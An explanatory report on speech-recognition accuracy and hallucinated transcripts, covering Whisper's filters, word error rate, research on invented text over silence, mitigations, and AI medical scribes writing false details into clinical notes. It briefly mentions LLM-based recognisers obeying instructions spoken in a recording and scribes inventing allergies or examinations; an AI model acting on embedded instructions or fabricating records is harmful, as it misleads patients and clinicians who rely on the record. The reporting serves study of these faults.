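| No-speech probability | 0.01 | Above 0.6, if the average log-probability is also below −1 | Silence or background noise |

The first measure uses the probability p that the decoder gave to each of the n tokens it wrote:

average log-probability = (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

A value of −0.29 corresponds to a typical probability of about 75% per token, and −1 to about 37%. Because the value is an average, a single doubtful word may barely change it. If the model assigns a probability of 90% to each of 39 tokens but only 30% to the number in a drug dose, the average is −0.13, far from the warning level.

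Some of OpenAI's newer transcription models can report a probability for every token. In the company's example sentence, "Hey" has a probability of 35% and "ideally" 56%, while everything else is above 95%. An application could highlight low-probability words for a person to check.

The compression ratio relies on the fact that compression software stores a repeated passage only once. Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* gives the formula:

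compression ratio = length of the text / length of the compressed text

Ordinary sentences shrink only a little, but "Then we went home" repeated twenty times has a ratio above ten.

If either measure reaches its warning level, the software raises a setting called temperature, which makes its choice of tokens more random, and transcribes the piece again. The temperature starts at 0, which favours the most probable text, and rises in steps of 0.2 to 1. Whisper's developers, quoted in the GDELT Project's account of experiments with the model, acknowledged that the later attempts are less likely to loop but also less likely to be correct. Because of the randomness, the same recording can also produce different transcripts on different runs.

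Radford and colleagues found that the third measure, the no-speech probability, was not reliable enough alone, so the software treats a piece as silent only if the decoder's text also has a low average log-probability. If the decoder produces a sentence over silence with a high average log-probability, the sentence stays in the transcript, even with a no-speech probability of 90%. None of these rules compares the finished text with the recording, so a fluent, invented sentence that doesn't repeat itself can pass them all.

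Radford and colleagues called the rules a workaround. In tests on seven collections of long recordings, the full set reduced the average error rate only from 11.0% to 10.0%. Retrying at higher temperatures changed none of the seven error rates at the reported precision. Giving the decoder the previous text lowered five of them, but raised the rate on clips from a comedy show from 4.6% to 6.2%.

### How to count errors

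The word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. Software counts these errors by comparing the transcript with a reference that a person has written or checked, and finding the fewest changes that would turn one into the other.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this as "Take the bread and add butter", then added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter."

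| Spoken | Transcript | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| pick | take | 1 substitution |
| the bread and | the bread and | None |
| peanut | add | 1 substitution |
| butter | butter | None |
| (nothing) | in a large mixing bowl combine the softened butter | 9 insertions |

The speaker said six words, so

WER = (2 + 0 + 9) / 6 ≈ 183%

The rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit to how many words a recogniser can insert.

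Now suppose the same nine invented words appear in the transcript of a 1,000-word interview. They add 9/1,000, or 0.9 percentage points, to the error rate. A recogniser that made 50 ordinary mistakes in the interview would go from 5.0% to 5.9%, and a buyer comparing products might hardly notice the difference. Averaging over many recordings can have a similar effect. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* weights results by audio length, so that large numbers of short clips don't dominate. If the sentence about bread lasted three seconds, its 183% error rate would add about 0.02 percentage points to the average of an eight-hour test weighted this way.

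The WER also depends on how the testers standardise the two texts before counting errors. Many testers now use the rules that Radford and colleagues wrote for Whisper. These rules cut the WER by up to half on some collections, and on three of them they lowered Whisper's WER noticeably more than its rivals'. They also delete "um" and "uh", so the WER doesn't measure whether a transcript has kept a witness's hesitations.

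Sometimes the reference transcript is wrong. Artificial Analysis corrected one from the European Parliament that had left out a speaker's opening "Thank you" and changed "it's" to "it is". A recogniser that transcribed the speech exactly would have lost points for including the "Thank you".

### Designs that stay closer to the sound

Most modern recognisers have an encoder, but they differ in how they turn its output into text. The simplest common method is connectionist temporal classification, or CTC. At each moment in the recording, the model outputs either a piece of text or a blank. Software then merges repeats and removes the blanks. If each piece is a single letter and a dash marks the blank, "b b u t – t e r r" becomes "butter". The blank between the two t's keeps them from merging.

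A CTC model makes all these choices at once, without basing any of them on the text chosen for other moments. This makes it fast, but *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) points out that it doesn't inherently learn how words fit together. Its mistakes are therefore more likely to look like misspellings, which a reader can spot, than like fluent sentences that nobody said. The encoder can still learn some language patterns from the surrounding sound.

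A transducer adds a small network that keeps track of the text so far. At each moment, the model either writes a token or moves on to the next bit of sound. It doesn't need to wait for the end of the recording, so it suits live captions. Whisper's decoder is less constrained, because no rule ties each token to a particular moment in the recording.

The newest designs use a large language model as the decoder. Alibaba's Qwen-Audio recogniser works this way, and Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3* describes another such recogniser, released in December 2026. An encoder processes the sound, a small adapter converts the result into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the transcript. Mistral found that starting from a larger language model helped with the names of medicines, places and well-known people. Knowing drug names should help when a doctor mumbles one, but it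 could also lead the model to write a familiar name in place of a rare one.

The table compares some of the models that Srivastav and colleagues tested on short English recordings in March 2026. Speed is the number of hours of audio each model transcribed in one hour on the same type of processor.

| Model | How it writes text | WER | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 1.1B | CTC | 7.40% | 2,730 |
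| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2 | Transducer | 6.05% | 3,390 |
| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | Transformer decoder | 7.44% | 146 |
| Cohere Transcribe | Transformer decoder | 5.42% | 525 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | Large language model | 5.63% | 418 |

These models also differ in size and training data, so the table can't show the effect of the design alone. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) allows a fairer comparison because it puts either a single CTC layer or a transformer decoder on top of the same kind of encoder. In Srivastav and colleagues' tests on five European languages, the large version with the decoder had a WER of 4.39%, compared with 5.84% for the CTC version, but the CTC version was about seven times as fast.

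CTC models have since improved. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 470 million weights, less than a third as many as the largest Whisper. In September 2026 it was the fastest model in the same ranking, and a version with more training data was only 0.7% behind the most accurate model, which used a large language model. IBM's model learned partly from a language model's predictions during training, but it doesn't need a language model to transcribe. A hospital that wants accurate transcripts therefore no longer has to choose a recogniser that can write freely, at least for short English recordings.

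### Accuracy in 2026

In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* gave the best systems a WER of around 2% in English. An Alibaba preview model led with 1.7%, followed by ElevenLabs' Scribe v3 with 1.9% and Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2 with 2.0%. OpenAI's GPT Transcribe scored 3.3%. These figures are lower than those of Srivastav and colleagues partly because the tests differ. Half of the Artificial Analysis score comes from speech meant for voice assistants, and the company corrected the reference transcripts for the rest.

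General chat models can now transcribe well too. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error rate of 2.8% with a high reasoning setting and 3.6% with a low one, though the extra reasoning made it about five times slower. According to The Decoder, Google had not trained the Gemini models specifically for transcription. Artificial Analysis instructs such models to write down the words they hear, and a model that follows written instructions may also follow spoken ones. Not all general models that can chat about audio transcribe it accurately, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Flash had an error rate of 13.5%.

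The best recognisers probably match professional transcribers on clear English. In 2022, Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with five professional services on 25 recordings. The four services that used only human transcribers had error rates a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's, and the fifth, whose transcribers had computer assistance, was 1.15 points lower. In the Artificial Analysis test, the best systems now make fewer than half as many errors as Whisper large-v2.

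Recognisers make more errors in harder conditions. In Srivastav and colleagues' March tests on long English recordings, such as interviews and company earnings calls, the best system had a WER of 7.32% and Whisper large-v3 had 11.2%. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) reports an average WER of 5.2% across 60 other languages. Accuracy also varies between speakers of the same language.

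Public tests may also overstate the models' accuracy, because developers can train on the test recordings or similar ones. Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) introduced private recordings for this reason, with separate scores for scripted and conversational speech and for American and other accents. The private results don't count towards the default ranking, partly because the companies that supplied the recordings also sell training data to developers.

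The same model can be more accurate on one company's service than on another's. Artificial Analysis measured an error rate of 4.1% for Whisper large-v3 on one service and 10.1% on another. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain the gap, but each company chooses its own software for cutting up recordings and catching bad output. A clinic that buys a product "based on Whisper" would have to test that product to know its error rate.

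## Why do speech recognisers write words that nobody said?

A hallucinated transcript is fluent text from a speech recogniser that matches nothing in the audio. It lacks the clue that an ordinary mishearing usually gives readers by keeping some of the original sound. For example, most readers would recognise "orchestra violence", a mishearing cited by Koenecke and colleagues, as "orchestra violins".

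### Prediction without evidence

Whisper's decoder predicts each token from the text so far and the sound. In clear speech, the sound rules out almost every token but the right one. During a long pause, or over the hum of a fridge, the sound doesn't make any word more likely than another. The decoder then relies almost entirely on the text so far, like an ordinary language model, and fills the gap with whatever usually comes next in a caption. After a story, that may be "Thank you for watching!" OpenAI has given a similar explanation, quoted in The Decoder, that the models try to predict the next word and transcribe the audio at the same time.

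Whisper probably learned some of this behaviour from web captions. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, point out that recordings of silence, noise or music can come with unrelated text, and a model trained on such pairs learns to produce text for those sounds. The decoder leaves a piece of audio blank only if it assigns a higher probability to stopping than to any word. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, argues that Whisper is worse at stopping than at anything else.

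Even when someone is speaking, a recogniser can replace a spoken word with a more likely one. *Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 700 artificial recordings in which an unexpected word sounds much like the expected one, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them (22%). Qwen2-Audio, which has a large language model as its decoder, did so in 251 (36%). The sentences were designed to cause this error, so these rates don't apply to normal speech. But they fit the idea that a recogniser with a stronger language model relies more on which words are likely.

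Whisper's internal states seem to differ between speech and noise. Glazer and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the decoder's states for 400 clips with speech and 400 without. At many layers it sorted every test clip correctly, although Whisper had produced confident text for both kinds. The classifier used states from after the transcript was complete, so it may partly have detected typical invented phrases rather than the absence of speech. Either way, the network contains information that could have been used to flag the invented text.

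Chat systems also invent things, but their readers have more ways to find out. If a chat system gives the wrong opening date for a bridge, anyone can look the date up. Checking whether a remark in a transcript is true doesn't show whether anyone said it, since people sometimes lie and an invented remark may happen to be true. Only the recording can show what was said, and if someone has deleted it, the only evidence left is the memory of the people who were there.

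### Invented sentences in recorded interviews

Koenecke and colleagues carried out the first large study of the problem by researchers outside OpenAI. They used interviews with 437 people from AphasiaBank, a research archive. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes it harder to speak. Interviewers asked the speakers to describe pictures, retell fairy tales or talk about their lives.

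The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 clips of about one sentence each. They ran every clip through OpenAI's Whisper service twice in spring 2023. Because Whisper often invented different text on each run, they looked for clips whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more than the person had said. They checked these clips by hand and found invented text in the transcripts of 187, or 1.4% of all clips.

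The researchers found inventions in 312 transcripts and classed 38% of these as harmful. About half of the harmful ones involved violence, sexual content or stereotypes. Others contained made-up names, family ties or illnesses, or language like a video presenter's. When one speaker was trying to describe a boy taking an umbrella, Whisper added that someone had "killed a number of people". Another speaker said that three men took care of her or him, and Whisper added an uncle and the line "So I was able to command the inmates."

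Whisper invented text for 1.7% of the clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The gap remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and background, at 1.8% against 1.1%. Pauses are a likely cause. On average, 41% of a clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for the control group.

Pauses probably don't explain the whole gap, though. In the study's statistical model, a difference in pauses of that size raises the odds of an invention by about 28%. Aphasia raises them by a further 44%, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out chance. Pauses are also a poor guide to which clips will contain inventions. Among speakers with aphasia, clips with inventions were 42.4% voiceless, compared with 40.6% for the rest.

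In December 2023, the researchers ran the 187 clips again, and only 12 (6%) still produced invented text. Nine of the 12 came from speakers with aphasia. Some improvement was inevitable, because the team had picked these clips for failing at least once and the failures were partly random. But the clips had produced invented text in 83% of runs that spring, so chance can't explain such a large drop. Koenecke and colleagues attribute the improvement to a November update to Whisper.

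They also ran the 187 clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable invented text. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But the comparison favoured the rivals, because the clips had been selected for Whisper's failures. A rival that invented text for an entirely different 1.4% of the full set of clips would have shown no invented text in this test.

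The 1.4% is probably an undercount. The method missed any invented text that came out the same both times, and a phrase like "Thank you for watching!" could easily do that. The researchers also left out text in other languages, although Whisper sometimes produced it when set to write English. One such transcript repeated a phrase in Chinese and ended by thanking viewers.

### Recordings without any speech

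The correct transcript of a recording without speech is blank, so any words in it are invented. In 2025, Mateusz Barański and colleagues at AGH University in Krakow tested Whisper large-v3 on a large collection of such recordings. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports that the model wrote text for 40.3% of them. Expressions of thanks, subtitle endings and filler words were common. The paper's own tests produced the transcripts "i'm the best" for a recording of a rooster and "the train is coming up" for a car horn.

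Zolkepli, who works for the Malaysian company Scicom, tested the same model on 1,810 clips and counted the results in two ways.

| Recording | Clips | Output contains words | Any output at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone | 42 | 61.9% | 100% |
| Music | 600 | 97.0% | 100% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 89.9% | 100% |

The last column includes transcripts that contain only a full stop. Whisper produced transcripts like this for more than a third of the room-tone clips. The music figures may be slightly too high because some tracks could contain singing.

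### Why published rates run from about 1% to 100%

The type of audio makes the biggest difference. Zolkepli searched several public collections for clips in which Whisper got stuck repeating itself or wrote words when a voice detector found no speech. Such clips made up 54.7% of a sample from AudioSet, which consists of YouTube clips with a lot of background noise. The figure was 2.9% for recorded meetings and 0.05% for parliamentary speeches. GigaSpeech also draws on YouTube, along with podcasts, but its recordings are cut to the parts where people speak, and its rate was 0.41%. Developers who test on trimmed collections like this will rarely see the problem.

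The rate also varies among recordings of speech. Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, used a language model to compare transcripts with what people had said. It found inventions in 0.3% of Whisper large-v3's transcripts of audiobook clips, 4.5% for medical consultations, 15.4% for court hearings and 17.6% for air traffic control. These figures are rough. On a set of difficult cases, the language model agreed with a human judge 60% of the time, and two humans agreed 71% of the time. The model also compared only text, not audio, so it may have counted some badly misheard words as inventions.

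What researchers count matters nearly as much. Three studies ran Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short clips of drills, engines and other city noise:

- Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, counted any output and got 99.97%.
- Aparin and colleagues first applied Whisper's usual two-part test for silence and still got about 96%, because Whisper is often confident in what it invents.
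- Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala describe discarding text on the no-speech probability alone, which is easier to trigger, and got 76%.

In Wang and colleagues' test, the model transcribed 55% of the clips as the single word "so". Only 8.5% of the invented transcripts were longer than five tokens. A researcher who counted only whole invented phrases could therefore have reported a rate below 10% for the same model and sounds.

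Some reports count whole transcripts instead of short clips. Fortune (2024) describes a University of Michigan researcher who found inventions in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings. This sounds far worse than 1.4%, but the two figures are compatible. Koenecke and colleagues' clips lasted about ten seconds, so a 20-minute meeting would contain 120 of them. If each had a 1.4% chance of an invention, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be

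1 − 0.986^120 ≈ 82%

For an hour-long meeting it would be over 99%.

### Other recognisers do it too

Later work found the same problem in recognisers from companies other than OpenAI. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven recognisers on 57,390 short clips from companies' earnings calls. They picked the clips on which the recognisers disagreed most and removed those without speech. Paid annotators then listened to the remaining 3,611 clips and marked any text that didn't correspond to a sound in the recording. Whisper large-v3 invented text in 23.8% of these clips. NVIDIA's Canary-1B and Parakeet, which is a transducer, did so in about 34%.

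These percentages are much higher than in everyday use because the researchers chose difficult clips, but they allow a minimum estimate for the whole collection. Annotators marked inventions or repetition loops in 858 of large-v3's transcripts. Even if all the clips they didn't hear were free of such errors, that would be 1.5% of the collection, close to the rate in the AphasiaBank interviews. The minimum for Parakeet is 2.1%.

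Most of the inventions were short and dull. The most common were "you", "thank you" and "okay", and on average a recogniser's ten most common phrases made up 55% of what it invented. But a language model rated more than a quarter of every recogniser's inventions as severe, meaning that they changed or contradicted the speaker's meaning. Some occurred in transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6.25%. Frieske and Shi had earlier found, in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024), that the error rate couldn't distinguish models that invent text from models that don't. They proposed disturbing the audio slightly and checking whether the model starts to invent text.

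CTC models, which don't base each piece of text on what they have already written, are less prone to the problem, but one still wrote text for 13.5% of the UrbanSound8K clips in Wang and colleagues' test. Atwany and colleagues also concluded that models without a decoder invent less, but only relative to their total errors. In their results for medical consultations, Wav2Vec2, a model of this kind, invented text in 13.7% of cases, three times as often as Whisper large-v3, because it made many more mistakes of every sort.

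Recognisers built on large language models have the same weakness. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested Qwen2-Audio and a small version of Mistral's Voxtral. Both rarely invented text when transcribing parliamentary speeches, but the rate reached 20% on noisier phone calls. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) describes some other faults that come with the language model, such as translating speech without being asked, or carrying out an instruction in the recording instead of writing it down.

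### Removing the silence, or the phrases

The simplest remedy is to remove silence from the recording before transcription. A separate voice detector marks the stretches that contain speech, and software cuts out the rest. *WhisperX* (2023) combines Whisper with such a detector. On two collections of long recordings, it inserted fewer words than plain Whisper and repeated itself less.

Detectors can also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that Silero, a popular detector, classified only 61% of the clips correctly in one set of environmental sounds, so much of the noise would still have reached Whisper. Detectors also can't do much about invented text in clips where people are speaking, which is where all the earnings-call cases occurred.

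Another approach is to delete known invented phrases from the transcript. Zolkepli merged four public lists into a collection of 40,891 such phrases in 100 languages. Whisper's output exactly matched one of these phrases for 54% of a set of clips without speech. But most entries had appeared only once in the source lists, so no list will be complete. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a shorter list from one set of sounds and tried it on UrbanSound8K, where it lowered the rate only from 76.1% to 75.4%. A list also removes "thank you" when somebody really said it. The method is safest when a voice detector has already found no speech in the clip.

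A program could instead flag suspicious text for a person to check, but current detectors of invented text are not very good. Barański and colleagues trained one on Whisper's internal states. It found 58.5% of the inventions in their test clips, and nearly half of its warnings were false alarms. General language models did worse, even when given the correct transcript. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) found that telling a language model about Whisper's typical inventions made the model's warnings more precise, but simple classifiers based on features of the text still did better.

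### Changing the network

Wang and colleagues tried to fix Whisper itself by changing its decoder, which has 20 attention heads in each layer. Each head determines which earlier parts of the text the decoder draws on. They switched off one head position at a time across all the layers and measured how often Whisper still wrote words nobody said when given city noise. Switching off the three worst positions together cut this rate from 99.97% to 24.1%, but raised the word error rate on clear audiobooks from 2.1% to 3.6%.

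They then switched the three heads back on and retrained only those, using 105 hours of noise and music paired with blank transcripts. The rate fell to 15.5%, and the word error rate rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When they retrained the whole decoder the same way, the model almost completely stopped writing text over noise, but it also got every word of the audiobooks wrong.

Steering changes the numbers inside the network as it runs, without retraining. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala collected the decoder's internal states for noise clips that had produced text and for noise clips that had correctly stayed blank. They worked out the directions in which the two groups differed most, then removed those components during transcription. For a single direction b of length one, the calculation is

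h′ = h − α(h · b)b

where h is the original state and α sets the strength. If h is (3, 4), b is (1, 0) and α is 1, the result is (0, 4): the component along b has disappeared and the rest is unchanged. Real states have over a thousand numbers, and the researchers removed four directions. This raised the no-speech probability for noise, so that Whisper's filter discarded more invented text.

Steering every recording also made Whisper discard real speech, so the researchers tried a gated version that first transcribes each clip normally and steers only if the no-speech probability is at least 5%. The table compares both versions with voice detection.

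| Method | Text over noise, average of three collections | Word error rate on clear audiobooks | Spoken clips discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 unchanged | 47.2% | 4.1% | 0.04% |
| Voice detection first (WhisperX) | 5.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Gated steering | 4.1% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Steering every clip | 0.9% | 13.0% | 10.5% |

Voice detection looks like the best choice here for most purposes, since it removed nearly as much invented text as gated steering without reducing accuracy. However, audiobooks are an easy test for it because the narrator speaks clearly and seldom pauses for long.

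A remedy that works in one language can also do damage in another. Aparin and colleagues steered the encoder instead of the decoder and reduced the hallucination rate on their full set of noise clips from 86.9% to 27.3%. The word error rate on one English collection rose from 5.8% to 8.7%, while the share of wrong characters on the matching Chinese collection rose from 9.3% to 59.9%. The tool they used to find the relevant features had probably not been trained on Chinese speech.

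### Training on silence and on speech

Training on blank transcripts teaches a model to write less, but not necessarily to recognise silence. Zolkepli compared OpenAI's models with two versions that the Malaysian developer Mesolitica had retrained on Malay speech and on noise with blank transcripts. Each model also transcribed computer-generated recordings of phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", where the correct transcript was the phrase itself.

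| Model | Wrote words over non-speech sounds | Recovered phrases that were really spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 98.8% | 63.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 89.9% | 69.8% |
| Whisper large-v3-turbo | 80.7% | 68.0% |
| Mesolitica, from large-v2 | 76.0% | 31.3% |
| Mesolitica, from turbo | 9.3% | 41.1% |

The quietest model missed most of the spoken phrases and returned nothing for 58% of clips in which a speaker repeated a word or phrase. Zolkepli concludes that it had learned a general tendency not to write. That may be right, but the two Malay models had also become much worse at other languages, and the phrases came from 83 other languages. The Mesolitica model based on large-v2 recovered even fewer phrases although it was still noisy, so silence training can't be the only reason phrases were missed.

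Zolkepli's own experiment gives better evidence, because it changes only the training data. It works as follows:

1. Take the list of invented phrases and keep those that researchers had recorded at least twice.
2. Generate recordings of the phrases in various voices, and discard any that a recogniser can't understand.
3. Retrain Whisper on noise, music and silence with blank transcripts, along with some ordinary speech.
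4. Retrain another copy with the same settings and data, plus 22,845 of the generated recordings with the phrases as their transcripts.

Zolkepli repeated the comparison with 33 different training settings. Adding the spoken phrases made Whisper write words for fewer voiceless clips in 31 of the 33 pairs and recover more spoken phrases in 32. Among the copies trained without the phrases, the one that wrote words for the fewest voiceless clips (7.1%) recovered only 29.2% of the phrases, and its word error rate on audiobooks tripled.

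The best copy trained with the phrases wrote words for one of the 42 room-tone clips, compared with 26 for the original. It recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. It wrote words for 47.8% of voiceless clips from real recordings, down from 99.9%. The original's rate was bound to be high because Zolkepli had gathered most of these clips by looking for recordings that made Whisper fail.

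However, this copy's word error rate on English audiobooks rose from 3.5% to 4.1%, just above the 4.0% that Zolkepli treats as the limit for a usable product. Across 58 languages, its average share of wrong characters rose from 30.5% to 39.8%, and every other retrained copy also got worse on this test.

It also isn't clear that the particular phrases matter. Adding recordings of them reduced the share of training clips with blank transcripts from 77% to 47%, and Zolkepli regards this change as part of how the method works. But adding 22,845 recordings of different sentences would have reduced the share just as much, and the experiment didn't test this.

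### Do later models inherit the fault?

Developers often train a new recogniser on Whisper's transcripts, because paying people to transcribe thousands of hours of audio is expensive. They know that Whisper invents text, so they filter out transcripts that look wrong. Zolkepli argues that filtering cleans the data but doesn't stop the new model from inventing text. The clips that remain are ones Whisper transcribed correctly, and nearly all of them contain speech. The new model never gets an example of music with a blank transcript, so nothing in its training teaches it to leave music blank.

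The argument is plausible and applies to several widely used models. Distil-Whisper, a smaller and faster version of Whisper, was trained on Whisper's transcripts. So were two recent NVIDIA models, Canary-1B-v2 and Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3, through a filtered collection called Granary. But Zolkepli bases the claim on published descriptions of how these models were made and didn't test any of them on silence.

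Tests by others give mixed results. *Distil-Whisper* (2023) reports that the smaller model made 1.3 times fewer repetition errors than Whisper large-v2 on long recordings, and that its rate of inserted words was 1.2 points lower. Atwany and colleagues' figures allow a comparison by type of recording.

| Recording | Whisper large-v2 | Distil-Whisper large-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 15.8% | 11.2% |
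| Medical consultations | 6.9% | 5.2% |
| Court hearings | 15.5% | 14.3% |
| Air traffic control | 19.6% | 29.6% |

The smaller model produced somewhat less invented text in the first three settings and much more in the fourth, so it still had the problem but didn't simply reproduce its teacher model's behaviour. Whisper large-v3 is a similar case, since most of its training transcripts came from large-v2. In Zolkepli's tests, large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of the room-tone clips and large-v2 for 85.7%, though both produced some output for every clip.

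Different recognisers also tend to invent the same phrases. Barański and colleagues found 13 that all seven of their models had produced. This is weak evidence that the models inherited them, because "okay", "question" and "thank you" are common on earnings calls, and unrelated models could easily have picked them up. A better test would train two copies of the same model on the same audio, one with Whisper's filtered transcripts and one with transcripts written by people, and then test both on silence.

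Developers can also add the missing examples to the training data. NVIDIA did this for Canary-1B-v2, adding non-speech audio to reduce invented text. Zolkepli's results suggest testing such a model on quiet and repeated speech as well as noise, because a model that had only learned to write less would still do well on noise.

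## What harm do transcription errors do, and to whom?

Most transcription errors do no harm, because nobody acts on the wrong word. They become dangerous when a transcript, or a summary based on one, enters a record that other people rely on. The most evidence comes from medicine, because AI scribes have spread quickly there. More than 40% of Australian doctors use one, according to a Digital Rights Watch report that Cullen (2026) cites in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* England's health service uses 27 AI scribe products, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*.

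### From the consulting room to the record

*Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* describes how a typical American ambient scribe works. The doctor asks everyone present for permission, presses a button in a phone app and talks to the patient as usual. A draft note usually appears less than a minute after the doctor stops the recording. At Stanford, the software fills in the history, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan, according to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. Another section of the note records that the doctor told the patient about the scribe and reviewed the text.

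Two models usually produce the draft note. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* describes a scribe that Singapore General Hospital built for itself. A speech recogniser writes the transcript, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, turns it into a clinical note. The note can be wrong because the recogniser made a transcription error or because GPT-4o misreported a correct transcript.

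| Step | Example of an error | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A cough hides the patient's answer | The doctor, if the draft leaves a visible gap |
| Transcription | The recogniser writes a similar-sounding drug name | The doctor, or anyone who checks the recording |
| Drafting the note | The language model records a planned test as done | The doctor, or anyone who checks the transcript |
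| Review and signature | The doctor approves the draft without reading it closely | The patient, if the patient sees the note |
| Later use | Staff copy the error into a letter or prescription | The patient, a pharmacist or another doctor |

A consultation about an injured arm shows how the second model can go wrong. The doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, and immediately took it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One scribe's note said "Thumb spica applied", and a second product made the same kind of mistake. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found no category for this error in the published classifications. The first scribe had received the conversation as text, so speech recognition can't have caused its error. Even a transcript with a word error rate of zero can therefore lead to a note describing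 a treatment the patient never had.

### What "one note in three" means

Fox and colleagues ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Of these, 57 were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Two of the products listened to audio. The third received a transcript and wrote two notes per consultation in different formats, which brought the total to 565 notes. The researchers then looked for errors in three steps:

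1. Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, mostly for one kind of error at a time, and proposed 13,678 errors.
2. It dropped those it rated as unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each compared these with the full transcript, under instructions to reject any that they could defensibly reject. A third model settled disagreements, and 618 findings survived.

Many of the 618 findings are duplicates, because more than one search could find the same error. The researchers estimate that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors, though a cruder grouping method gave between 352 and 529.

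At least one finding survived in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%), hence the title's "one note in three". The most in any note was 18. Based on the estimate of 265 distinct errors, affected notes contained about 1.5 each on average. The models rated most of the surviving findings as serious enough to plausibly affect treatment or safety, but the study involved no real patients, so it can't show how many people such errors would harm.

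The table shows the five largest groups.

| Error | Findings | Distinct errors (estimate) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medicines | 111 | 47 | The note halved the full dose of paracetamol |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | A patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Missing diagnosis | 53 | 32 | The doctor suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave only the advice |
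| Invented date | 44 | 20 | "Yesterday" became a specific day in August 2026 |
| Examination that never happened | 42 | 13 | A telephone call produced a physical examination |

Some of these errors are less worrying because a scribe connected to the patient's record wouldn't need to guess a name and would know the date of the visit. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a finding falls to 24.8%. But filling gaps can be dangerous elsewhere. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

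The product that worked from transcripts didn't have to recognise speech, so its results give a rough idea of how much of the problem comes from summarising. It had surviving findings in 21.3% of its notes, compared with 40.4% and 42.3% for the products that worked from audio. Mishearing may explain part of the difference, but the products also differ in other ways, so the study can't show how much.

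### How strict the count was

The figure of one in three depends heavily on how strictly the models judged the errors. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review the same proposed errors again for a fifth of the notes. This time, it kept any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if minor or arguable. The share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The figure also depends on the model, since GPT-5.5 alone flagged 54.8% of the notes under the strict instructions.

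Two doctors checked samples of the findings that the models had accepted. The researchers had mixed in 13 rejected findings, and the doctors didn't know which were which. One doctor, an author of the study, upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings, and an independent doctor upheld all 12 in another sample. They also upheld all 13 rejected findings. The strict review may therefore have thrown out many real errors, but doctors asked to check a list of suspected errors may also tend to agree with it.

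The strict review rejected a particularly large share of the reported omissions, since whether a missing fact belonged in the note is often a matter of judgement. Omissions made up 23% of the surviving findings, compared with 54% to 86% of the errors in earlier audits. They are also hard for a doctor to catch, because nothing in the remaining text looks wrong. Automatic checkers have trouble detecting them too. In a companion study by the same group, language models scored only 0.50 to 0.63 at telling clean notes from notes with something missing, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.79 to 0.94 for notes with added or altered content.

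Fox and colleagues sell tools for evaluating AI, so they have an interest in showing that scribes need evaluation. But they published their prompts and all 618 findings, so other researchers can apply a different standard.

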